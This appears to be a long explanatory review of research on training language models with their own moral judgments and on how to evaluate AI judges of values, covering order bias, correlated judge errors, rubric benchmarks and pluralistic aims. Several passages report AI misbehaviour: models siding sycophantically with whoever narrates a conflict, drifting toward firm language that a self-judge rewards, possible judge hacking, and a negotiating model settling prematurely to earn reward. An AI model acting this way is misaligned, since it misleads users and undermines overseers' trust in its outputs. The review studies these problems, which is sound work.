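The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowd workers had rated. When the untrained 4B model picked the same argument in both orders, it agreed with the raters 78.5% of the time, close to the 31B model's 80.4%. But it left 33.5% of the pairs undecided, mostly because its pick changed with the order of presentation, compared with 10.7% for the 31B model.

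Agreement also depended on how strongly the raters preferred one argument. The 4B judge agreed with them 93.3% of the time when their preference was strong and 55.0% when it was barely present. Eight answers by one model to one prompt are presumably often close in quality, so many of the judge's verdicts during training may have been little better than guesses. Judging each answer in seven pairings averages out some random error, but not a bias that affects every verdict, such as a preference for firm language.

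After training, the 4B judge left 47.3% of the human-written pairs undecided. Flips rose from 29.9% to 38.5%, and declared ties rose from 3.6% to 8.8%. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, its agreement with the raters hardly changed (82.4% before, 82.2% after), but those are probably the easier pairs.

The training made the model's moral verdicts less sensitive to order but its judgments of arguments more sensitive to it. The process rewarded the answers but did not reward consistent judging. If a developer kept the loop running, the judge might tell fewer and fewer answers apart, although the researchers measured the decline on human arguments, not the model's own.

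### Steadier verdicts and unchanged loyalties

The researchers tested the model on three existing benchmarks. MoralChoice contains 680 ambiguous dilemmas and 587 with a clear answer, each with two possible actions. ELEPHANT has 1,391 posts by people seeking advice about everyday conflicts. In MORABLES, the model chooses which of five morals fits a fable.

Instead of training the model, they also tried putting four worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute. In one version they chose examples of the behaviour they wanted, and in the other they picked examples at random from the same benchmark. The table gives percentages.

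| Measure | Before training | After training | Four chosen examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Verdict flips, clear dilemmas | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| Recognises ambiguity | 16.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 | 30.3 |
| Indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 | 81.4 |
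| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | – | – |

Training more than halved the flips on ambiguous dilemmas. Four examples reduced them more than training did, and didn't require a day on 32 chips. But some of the reduction from the examples may come from the model calling more dilemmas irresolvable, since giving that verdict in both orders doesn't count as a flip. Random examples raised the share of such replies by about 14 points while flips fell by 10. They also led the model to call 103 of the 587 clear dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5. This is less of a problem with training, which raised the recognition of ambiguity by 3 points, less than half the drop in flips. The trained model called 3 of the clear dilemmas irresolvable.

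A model shows moral sycophancy when it is given each party's version of a conflict and sides with the narrator both times. The trained model did this in 44.0% of cases, about the same as before training, but its advice had become much more direct. Directness counts as an improvement on ELEPHANT, but direct advice from a model that sides with whoever is asking could do more harm than hedged advice, because the user has less reason to doubt it.

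Accepting the user's framing means answering a question without challenging its assumptions, for example by telling a man how to make his sister apologise when it isn't clear that she did anything wrong. The model scored its own replies on this measure and on indirectness, so the grader changed along with the answers. The researchers therefore had the 31B model score the same replies. Its scores changed in the same direction, with indirect advice falling from 11.2% to 0.6% and accepted framing rising from 54.3% to 58.6%. But the rate of accepted framing in the original replies was about 5% by the model's own scoring and 54% by the 31B model's, so neither figure is a credible estimate of how common it is.

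The four chosen examples did reduce sycophancy substantially, to 26.8%, but they were themselves examples of avoiding it. Accepted framing also rose, to 29.0%. Making the model firmer by prompting therefore had the same side effect as training, and the effect was larger.

The researchers count sycophancy, framing and fables as tests of validity, and flips as a test of consistency. But sycophancy could just as well count as inconsistency, since the model gives incompatible verdicts on the same conflict depending on who describes it. On that reading, training made the model more consistent when the options changed places but not when the narrator changed, which is a narrower result than the title suggests.

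The fables are also a narrow test of moral judgment. The researchers describe MORABLES as their only benchmark with unambiguous right answers, but a right answer only identifies the fable's moral, not whether that moral is sound. Someone can know that the moral of the ant and the grasshopper is to prepare for winter and still think the ant should have shared its food. The drop of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8) may reflect poorer reading of allegories rather than worse moral judgment. There is therefore stronger evidence that training failed to improve the model's judgment than that training harmed it.

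### Why sycophancy didn't fall

One reason may be that the reward was unrelated to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training against a fixed reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highly rewarded ones. For example, if 45% of a model's answers flatter the user and 60% of its best-rewarded answers do (invented figures), training makes the model more flattering. If the two shares are equal, it does not. The DeepMind dilemmas were about characters in novels, so there was no user to flatter, and winning answers could hardly differ from losing ones in sycophancy. However, the proof assumes a fixed reward, and this judge changed.

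Training on a model's own preferences may increase sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices that a Gemma model made under Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The reward model gave extra reward for sycophancy, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. Adding a penalty made the trained models less sensitive to users' stated opinions, but didn't remove the effect entirely.

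On framing, the DeepMind researchers suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premises to build it on are those in the prompt. They haven't tested whether reaching verdicts and relying on the prompt's premises increase together during training. Another possible explanation is that every training prompt told the model to argue strictly within a framework someone else had chosen, so the model practised accepting a given frame 780 times per pass. A run without assigned frameworks would help to tell the two explanations apart.

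### More "must" and less "because"

To find out what the model had learned from the reward, the researchers compared 101 features of style and grammar in its answers from the first and second passes through the prompts. Fifty-eight of the features changed in the same direction in all three training runs (the main one and two variations).

The use of "must" and "should" rose by one standard deviation, or by 0.26 standard deviations after adjusting for the greater length of the answers. "Because" became 22% to 29% less common under four of the five frameworks but hardly changed under social contract theory. Sentences became shorter and simpler, and bullet points and bold text replaced headings and numbered lists. An early answer on state execution included the argument that a person has dignity because a rational agent can give itself the moral law, while a later one included the statement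 that "we must move beyond sentimentality".

Within each group of eight, answers with more "must" and "should" also earned more reward, and no other stylistic feature was more strongly linked to reward. The judge may favour firm language for its own sake, or it may favour these words because it rewards answers for following the prompt, which asked for a clear recommendation on what should be done.

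The new style didn't commit the model to any one school of ethics. Of the features, 86% moved in the same direction under every framework, and Kantian vocabulary became rarer even in the Kantian answers. The researchers call the style decisive but not dogmatic, partly because "can", "may" and "might" also became more common. This increase is weak support, because "can" often expresses ability rather than doubt, and these words became 13% less common under the Kantian prompts.

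### Two variations on the training

In one variation, the researchers removed the mask and rewarded the thinking as well as the answer. In the other, they kept the mask and replaced the dilemmas from novels with ones a model invented.

Both versions kept the gain in consistency, with flip rates within about a point of the main run's. The invented dilemmas produced most of the style at nearly full strength, so Hugo and Dostoevsky seem to have contributed little to it. Rewarding the thinking weakened the change in style and recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on the fables. However, the model accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often than in the main run.

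Sycophancy was 47.7% without the mask and 48.6% with the invented dilemmas, compared with 44.0% in the main run and 45.3% in the untrained model. Masking and good literature may each hold sycophancy down, but there was only one run of each version, so the main run may have come out low by chance. That would explain why two quite different changes appear to have the same effect. The published confidence intervals don't rule this out, because they cover variation between test questions and not between training runs. The researchers are right to attribute an effect to a change only if the other variation doesn't also show it.

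### Self-judging or rewarding good arguments

The result could have come from having the model judge itself, perhaps with some preference for its own style, or from rewarding the quality of arguments. To separate the two, the researchers would have to repeat the training with other judges, such as a frozen copy of the original 4B model and the 31B model. The reward for argument quality would be the more likely cause if all the trained models turned out firm but no less sycophantic, whereas self-judging would be more likely if only the self-judged model turned out that way.

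*What Is Missing* (2026), a paper on training with written critiques, calls the first two arrangements a moving judge and a fixed judge. It suggests, only as a hypothesis, that a moving judge may give unstable feedback.

Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that a fixed judge might not have solved the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports results for 12 combinations of models and fixed judges on tasks where accuracy could be measured. Training on the judge's verdicts produced no detectable overall improvement in accuracy, while training on rewards based on the correct answers improved one of the two models tested that way. When the judge was at least as large as the trained model, better judges were fooled less badly. Each combination had only two to four runs.

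Training on moral rewards can also lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't judge itself. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained Gemma-2-27B on a repeated game of cooperation, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring its moral reasoning. The model's accuracy on 200 questions from an ethics benchmark fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. It fell to the same level when the moral reward depended only on the model's actions, with no judge. A smaller Gemma model did slightly better after training.

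A judge that changes during training can be an advantage. *RecurSE* (2026) trained models to grade texts with rubrics while another copy checked their grading. A checker that shared the model's changing weights did better than a frozen one. It also scored higher than an outside model with 27 billion parameters on most tests, including 85.9% against 79.8% on HealthBench. But those models were learning to grade, and a skill that helps a model grade medical answers may not help it resist a one-sided story.

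Repeating only the judging would be a check that needs less compute than retraining. *DRACO* (2026), a study of training agents on long tasks, sent the requests that GPT-5.4 had judged during a run to the model being trained. That model matched GPT-5.4 well on only one of the judge's three jobs. The DeepMind researchers could send their stored pairs to the 31B model and count how often the winner changed. This would show whether the preference for "must" is specific to the small judge, but not what a model trained by the larger judge would have learned.

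Another limit is that the researchers trained only one size of model, and the 4B judge's frequent flips might matter less in a stronger one. No person rated the arguments the model wrote during training, so they may have improved, or the model may only have learned to write what its own judge favored. If the arguments did improve, the finding would be more interesting, because it would mean that better arguments hadn't led to better judgment.

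### Rewarding the verdict

Rewarding particular verdicts is a more direct way to change a model's moral judgment. For *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through 680 ambiguous dilemmas under utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and record which action each framework favoured. They then trained a 4B model separately for each framework. An answer gained 3 points if it chose the favoured action, lost 1 if it chose another action, and lost 3 if it was unclear. It also gained 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points. Even with the full word bonus, an answer that chose another action therefore scored only 1 point, less than the 3 for choosing the favoured action with no bonus.

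On 50 dilemmas held back from training, the model's scores for the three frameworks add up to 1. Training for utilitarianism raised that framework's score from 0.207 to 0.964, and training for deontology raised its score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics, which the model already favoured at 0.586, brought no improvement. These are the best scores reached at any point in training, so they slightly overstate its effect, especially for deontology, where the score later declined.

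An and Du changed the verdicts because they rewarded verdicts, whereas the DeepMind researchers rewarded arguments and mostly changed the style. But a utilitarian and a Kantian would disagree about which of An and Du's models had improved. The labels also come from Claude, so the models learned Claude's idea of each theory.

### Rewarding a checklist

Rubrics are a compromise between rewarding verdicts and rewarding arguments in general. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 human-written criteria, which cover the considerations a good answer should weigh and allow for more than one conclusion. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns these criteria into a reward: the weighted share of desirable criteria that an answer meets, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. An answer that gets 6 of 10 possible points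 on desirable criteria and 1 of 5 on undesirable ones has a reward of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

GPT-5 was too expensive to use as the judge throughout training, so the researchers taught a small model to imitate its verdicts. With the best of five training methods, Qwen2.5 7B's score on everyday dilemmas rose from 0.37 to 0.67, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.44 to 0.69. The gains were similarly large on questions about specific ethical theories, although the small judge agreed with only 69% of GPT-5's verdicts on those questions.

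Zhang and colleagues used the same rubrics to reward the models in training and to test them, so the models may have learned to mention the points that rubrics usually include. They didn't report whether the models became less sycophantic or more consistent. They found that high-scoring answers to moral questions resembled each other more than high-scoring answers to mathematics problems, and they take this as a sign that moral training doesn't need special methods to preserve variety. The similarity could also mean that the rubrics reward one style of answer, which would be a drawback on questions where people disagree.

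### Rewarding a value

*Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel to the DeepMind loop, but it scores answers against a single value. That value is "collective agency", defined as the growth of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote eight answers to each prompt, scored them itself and was trained on the scores. GPT-4.1 then compared answers from the trained and original models, seeing each pair in both orders. It judged the trained model's answer closer to the value in 87.2% of pairs, excluding those where its choice changed with the order. Training hardly changed the model's scores on mathematics, science and following instructions.

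This shows that a model can train itself towards a value that someone has described to it. Whether collective agency is a good value is a separate question, and people who distrust the pursuit of power would probably say it isn't. Most of the training prompts were practical tasks, such as planning a family holiday, where the value rarely conflicts with anything.

A follow-up, *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), included such conflicts. It trained Qwen3-14B on collective agency without any negotiation, then tested it on dilemmas in which two parties wanted different things. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in about 60% of the decided pairs when judging collective agency, but in only about 40% when judging how well they resolved the conflict. In one dilemma, a therapist's client had confessed to a crime for which someone else was in prison. The trained model recommended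 disclosing the truth anonymously, which the judge found vague and impractical. As in the DeepMind study, the model improved on what the reward measured but not on something its developers might have expected to improve with it, and here it got worse.

The researchers then trained another version of the model by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. The two had opposing aims, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and GPT-4o-mini scored the final proposal for collective agency. This version beat the original at resolving conflicts in 57% to 63% of the decided comparisons. But a negotiation that ended without agreement received no reward, which gave the model an incentive to settle. During training, it reached agreement more often and in fewer rounds, and the researchers concede that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise.

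## What a judge of values can be measured against

A developer who trains a model on its own moral verdicts needs something outside the model to compare them with. Researchers have tried human votes, models from other companies and criteria written by experts. Human votes expose a judge that always takes one side where people split, but a judge that always declares a tie scores almost perfectly. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a mixed panel provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Written criteria come closest to testing the reasons for a verdict, but the scores depend heavily on how the experts word the criteria.

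The right standard also depends on what a model should do when people disagree, and there are at least four defensible answers to that.

### The spread of human votes

Written as a formula, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a human split P and a judge's split Q is

JSD = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q),

where H is the entropy in bits and M is the average of the two splits.

Suppose 14 of the 25 people who read a moral vignette say yes and 11 say no. That 56 to 44 split has an entropy of 0.990. A judge that always says yes has an entropy of 0. The average of the two splits is 78 to 22, which has an entropy of 0.760. The divergence is that entropy minus the average of the two separate entropies, or 0.760 − 0.495 = 0.265. A judge that always declares a tie has a 50 to 50 split, because each tie counts as half a vote for each side. The average of that split and the readers' split is 53 to 47, and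 the divergence is only 0.003.

The table shows the same calculation for other splits. Lower is better.

| Judge | People split 56 to 44 | People split 70 to 30 | Everyone says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 0.265 | 0.169 | 0 |
| Always says no | 0.361 | 0.493 | 1 |
| Always declares a tie | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.311 |

The 70% limit excludes questions like those in the last column from the No-Consensus Benchmark, so a judge can score 0.03 or better on any question that remains by declaring a tie without reading it. A judge that tossed a coin would do equally well over enough runs. Adding some questions on which nearly everyone agrees would expose both judges.

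Radharapu and colleagues compared their judges with people's votes on the moral vignettes, the causation vignettes and the stories with two explanations. The more decisive a judge was, the less closely it matched the votes. This largely follows from arithmetic, because a judge that always picks one side can't be close to a vote that the researchers chose because it was nearly even. The result confirms that the judges were decisive, but it's weak evidence that they misread public opinion.

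A better test is whether a judge becomes less decisive on the questions that divide people more. A judge that always tied would get no credit, because its verdicts never vary. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, made a similar comparison with nine models and 1,000 pairs of sentences, each already labelled by 100 people. The task was to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The models disagreed with each other more on the pairs where people disagreed more, but the correlation was only 0.30.

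The votes are also imprecise. With 25 voters, a result of 14 to 11 has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the wider public could easily lean towards no. A vote also records only the answer, not the reason for it. One person may say that the bone-marrow patient should undergo the procedure because it saves four others, while another may give the same answer because she misread the story.

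### Judges from other companies

Another option is to have a different company's model judge the same texts. This helps with self-preference, since the judge wrote none of them. Developers also combine several models into a panel and take a majority vote. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, provided each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently.

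Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one collection of multiple-choice results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

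These shared errors distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company, because answers that repeated the key's mistakes counted as correct. The scores also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

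A formula from survey statistics converts shared errors into an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with no correlation count as nine, and nine that always err together count as one. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 judges. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sets of questions Kohli used.

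When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Choosing models from different families made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 for the two pairs from the same company and 0.39 for the rest. The two most similar judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Kohli counted any departure from the human majority as an error, even where people were nearly evenly split. If 55 people choose one answer, 45 choose another and all nine models side with the 45, this counts as nine errors, even though the models' answer is reasonable. On a divisive moral question, then, the models may share an opinion rather than a mistake. This doesn't explain the whole effect, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

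The newest models seem to be less independent still. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. They were right on 91% to 93% of 400 general pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

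On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Judging safety depends more on values than most of these tasks do, so some of the shared errors may reflect disagreement with the dataset's labels.

Hossain and colleagues got a more independent panel by adding five small open models to six leading ones, including three from Google. On the general pairs, this doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 because the small models made different mistakes, but they also made many more. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The researchers caution that the effective number describes how much independent information a panel contains and doesn't predict its accuracy.

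None of these studies used moral dilemmas, so their figures can't be applied directly to judges of values. Some evidence suggests that models from different companies also have similar opinions. Barmettler found more agreement among leading models from 19 families than among politicians in the same party, and Kohli cites a study by Jiang and colleagues (2025) in which models from different families gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. An outside judge can therefore catch a quirk of one model, such as a preference for its own phrasing, but probably not a moral view that most of the industry's models share.

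### Criteria for good reasoning

Comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people or other models reveals little about why the judge reached them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how closely models follow an organisation's own way of making decisions. In one field of work, models that differed greatly in how closely they followed it had similar accuracy, so their decisions alone didn't show which values they were applying.

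*MoReBench* scores a model's reasoning about moral scenarios. Its developers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates. For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed them. In one scenario, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. One criterion, invented here as an illustration, might be that the answer considers how the friend would feel.

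To find out whether people apply the criteria in the same way, the developers had two experts independently grade three models' answers to 100 scenarios. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two graders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.75 means that they agree on 87.5% of the criteria.

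The developers then compared model graders with the experts using the F1 score, which combines the share of a grader's positive marks that are right with the share of true positives it finds. They averaged the score over "met" and "not met". Random guessing would score at most 50 out of 100. They calculated the score separately for each of the three answering models and for two types of scenario, and reported each grader's lowest result. GPT-5 did best with 77.5. The open model gpt-oss-120b got 76.3 at about an eightieth of the cost, so the developers used it for the benchmark.

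Kappa and F1 are on different scales, so these figures don't show how far the model graders fall short of a human grader. The developers could have found out by scoring the second expert against the first in the same way.

They also ran a test that would suit any judge of moral arguments. One group of experts wrote a high-quality case for one conclusion in each of 30 dilemmas, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A test with 30 dilemmas could miss a modest lean, but the criteria at least didn't strongly favour one set of conclusions. The criteria did separate good from poor reasoning when the experts deliberately wrote both.

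Some criteria still favour one side. For example, one category penalises illegal or harmful advice, which disadvantages anyone who defends breaking an unjust law.

The philosophers Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. A good moral answer selects and organises the considerations that matter rather than listing them all, so it may omit considerations the model could identify. They therefore had models write criteria for 100 of the scenarios, as the experts had. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89.0% of the content of the human ones, whereas its ordinary answers had scored 70.9%. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, went from 53.5% to 86.2%.

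Small models nearly catch up, perhaps because they know most of the relevant considerations, or perhaps because a long list of criteria is bound to match most of another long list. Either way, Zhu and Lazar accept that writing criteria is a different skill from giving a well-reasoned answer, and people who ask a model for advice need the answer.

They also report that the models' criteria contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the experts' did. They counted a consideration as unique only if both a measure of textual similarity and GPT-5.4 classified it as unique. But GPT-5.4 was also one of the 11 models compared, and its own ratio was the highest at 4.44, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 2.88. GPT-5.4 may have written the best criteria, but another judge should have repeated the count.

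Their most damaging finding for *MoReBench* is that the wording of its rubrics affected the models' scores. They judged that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and rewriting them to meet it raised scores by 18.4 points on average. Two experts can agree closely on whether an answer meets a criterion even if the criterion is bad. A study that relies on written criteria therefore needs evidence that the criteria are good as well as evidence that the graders are reliable.

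### A model that criticises its own answer

Criteria can also guide a model while it is answering. In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues had each of six models write a tentative answer as a helpful assistant, then approve or revise it as a critic, all in a single reply. A legal critic had tools such as precedent and standards of evidence, an ethical critic had duties, consequences, virtues and care, and a psychological critic looked for cognitive biases. For comparison, a fourth critic was only told to reflect.

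The gains are more credible than those in self-judged training because the model didn't do the scoring. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong, answers were scored against a key. The psychological critic helped Google's Gemma 3 27B most. It corrected 75 wrong answers and changed 25 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 6.1 percentage points. On BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes and also has an answer key, the same critic corrected 59 answers and made 126 wrong, a net loss of 6.1 points.

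In 122 of those 126 cases, the critic had replaced a correct answer with a neutral one such as "cannot be determined". In one example, a neighbour with glasses works as an engineer for a technology company, and the question is who works as a developer. The model first chose him, then decided that an engineer might not be a developer. This is an error under the answer key, though some readers would call it careful reading. No-consensus questions have no answer key. Researchers could easily mistake overcorrection for better judgment on these questions, because a shift towards neutral answers would raise the neutrality rate and usually bring the model closer to a divided human vote.

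The paper's example of a successful correction seems to be wrong. The model was asked to name the most recent American president who had never been Time's Person of the Year. It first answered Gerald Ford, but the critic claimed that Ford had been chosen in 1974 and changed the answer to Donald Trump. Time chose King Faisal of Saudi Arabia in 1974 and Trump in 2016, so the first answer was right. A critique can sound rigorous and still make an answer worse, and readers are less likely to notice this when the subject is ethics.

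The largest gains were on 480 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. GPT-5 scored the replies, and one researcher checked 100 of its labels and found them consistent with the researcher's own. With the ethical critic, DeepSeek-V3 complied with the harmful request in 73% of its first drafts and 9% of its final answers. With simple reflection, the figures were 32% and 26%.

Most of the difference between those two drops comes from the first drafts. The prompts were the same, but DeepSeek's drafts were much more compliant when it was told that an ethical critic would follow. Comparing the final answers is fairer, and 9% is still much better than 26%. However, the main results don't include a run in which the models answered normally, so they don't show how much either critic improves on that.

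Li-Chen and colleagues showed that a model can improve some of its answers by reviewing them, and that the same review can make other answers worse. They didn't test moral dilemmas, though. Refusing to help with a crime is a different task from weighing two defensible choices, and a list of ethical theories may help more with refusing.

### Four things a model could aim for

No standard can settle what a model should do when reasonable people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to respect a range of values. A fourth option is to take a stand. The table applies these options to vegetarianism.

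| Aim | What the model does | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Present all reasonable views | Gives the case for each side | Criteria that list the main considerations |
| Match the population | Says yes as often as people do | Human votes |
| Follow a chosen perspective | Answers as, say, a Jain or a cattle farmer would | People who hold that perspective |
| Take a stand | Gives one answer and defends it | Criteria for the reasons, but nothing agreed for the answer |

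Sorensen and colleagues call the first aim Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. The case for it is that a model's advice influences people, so if the model arbitrarily picks one of several reasonable answers and states it confidently, it may push them towards that answer. Seeing all the reasonable views encourages people to deliberate. Deciding which views are reasonable is difficult, however. If the range is too wide, the model gives a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note models struggle with this.

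This aim also requires fairly long answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give such answers. An earlier system needed several models, each representing a community, and another model to combine their views. A judge that has to name a winner can't present every view, but it could give higher marks to a text that does.

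Matching the population, or distributional pluralism, makes most sense when a model stands in for a group, for example to try out a survey before people take it. It also preserves minority views across many answers, whereas training on average preferences treats them as noise. Sorensen and colleagues found early signs that standard alignment training makes models worse at this. But someone has to choose the population, and a general assistant with users worldwide has no obvious one. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. The result would be strange for individual users, because if people split 56 to 44 on vegetarianism, the model would tell 56 users in 100 to become vegetarian and the other 44 that they needn't.

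With steerable pluralism, the user or developer chooses a perspective and the model follows it faithfully. Many people want this. A Catholic hospital and a secular one may need different advice on the same case, and a model that can give only one kind of advice can't serve both. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation to a single user as a form of steering. Developers would still have to decide which perspectives to rule out, and a model told to answer "as a farmer" may produce a stereotype. Steering also makes it easy to give users only the opinions they already have, which is hard to tell from sycophancy.

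The case for taking a stand is that disagreement doesn't make every answer equally good. In the American South in 1800, a model that matched local opinion would often have defended slavery, and one that presented all views with local support would have included that defence. Some decisions also can't wait for agreement, such as when a model has to allocate a scarce medicine. But a popular model gives its answer to millions of people, so one company's mistake could spread much further than one adviser's.

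The aim may reasonably vary with the role. Radharapu and colleagues compare answerers to the first aim, debaters to steering, and judges to matching a population. The first two comparisons fit fairly well, since their answerers mentioned both sides and their debaters argued whichever side they were given. But the judges mostly picked a side and matched the human votes poorly. Still, if the roles have different aims, a model that is neutral as an answerer and decisive as a judge may be doing both jobs properly. Whether its decisiveness is a fault depends on how the developer wants to use the verdicts.

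### What a study of one-model judging should report

A reader can interpret the results of such a study only if the researchers say which aim they are testing. Beyond that, the experiments so far suggest these checks:

- Offer the same neutral option in every role, and report results with and without it.
- Report which side won each question as well as the share of ties.
- Repeat each verdict with the texts in the other order and with different answer words, and count the changes separately.
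- Vary the author and the side independently, so that a preference for a style doesn't look like a moral opinion.
- Send the same stored texts to judges from other companies. Where answers are known, report the effective number of judges. Kohli advises caution when it is less than half the panel's size. Where they aren't, report how often the judges agree, without treating agreement as proof.
- Treat each question as one observation. Three verdicts on each of 43 vignettes are not 129 independent results. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting every vote separately produced a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item once.
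- When using human votes, say who voted and how many there were. Include questions on which people agree, and show how a judge that always ties would score.
- When using written criteria, report how well the graders agree with people, and test whether equally good arguments for opposite conclusions get similar scores.
- If the verdicts are used for training, have a judge that took no part in it compare the model before and after. Also test the model on conflicts told from each party's side, since steadier verdicts can leave its sycophancy unchanged.
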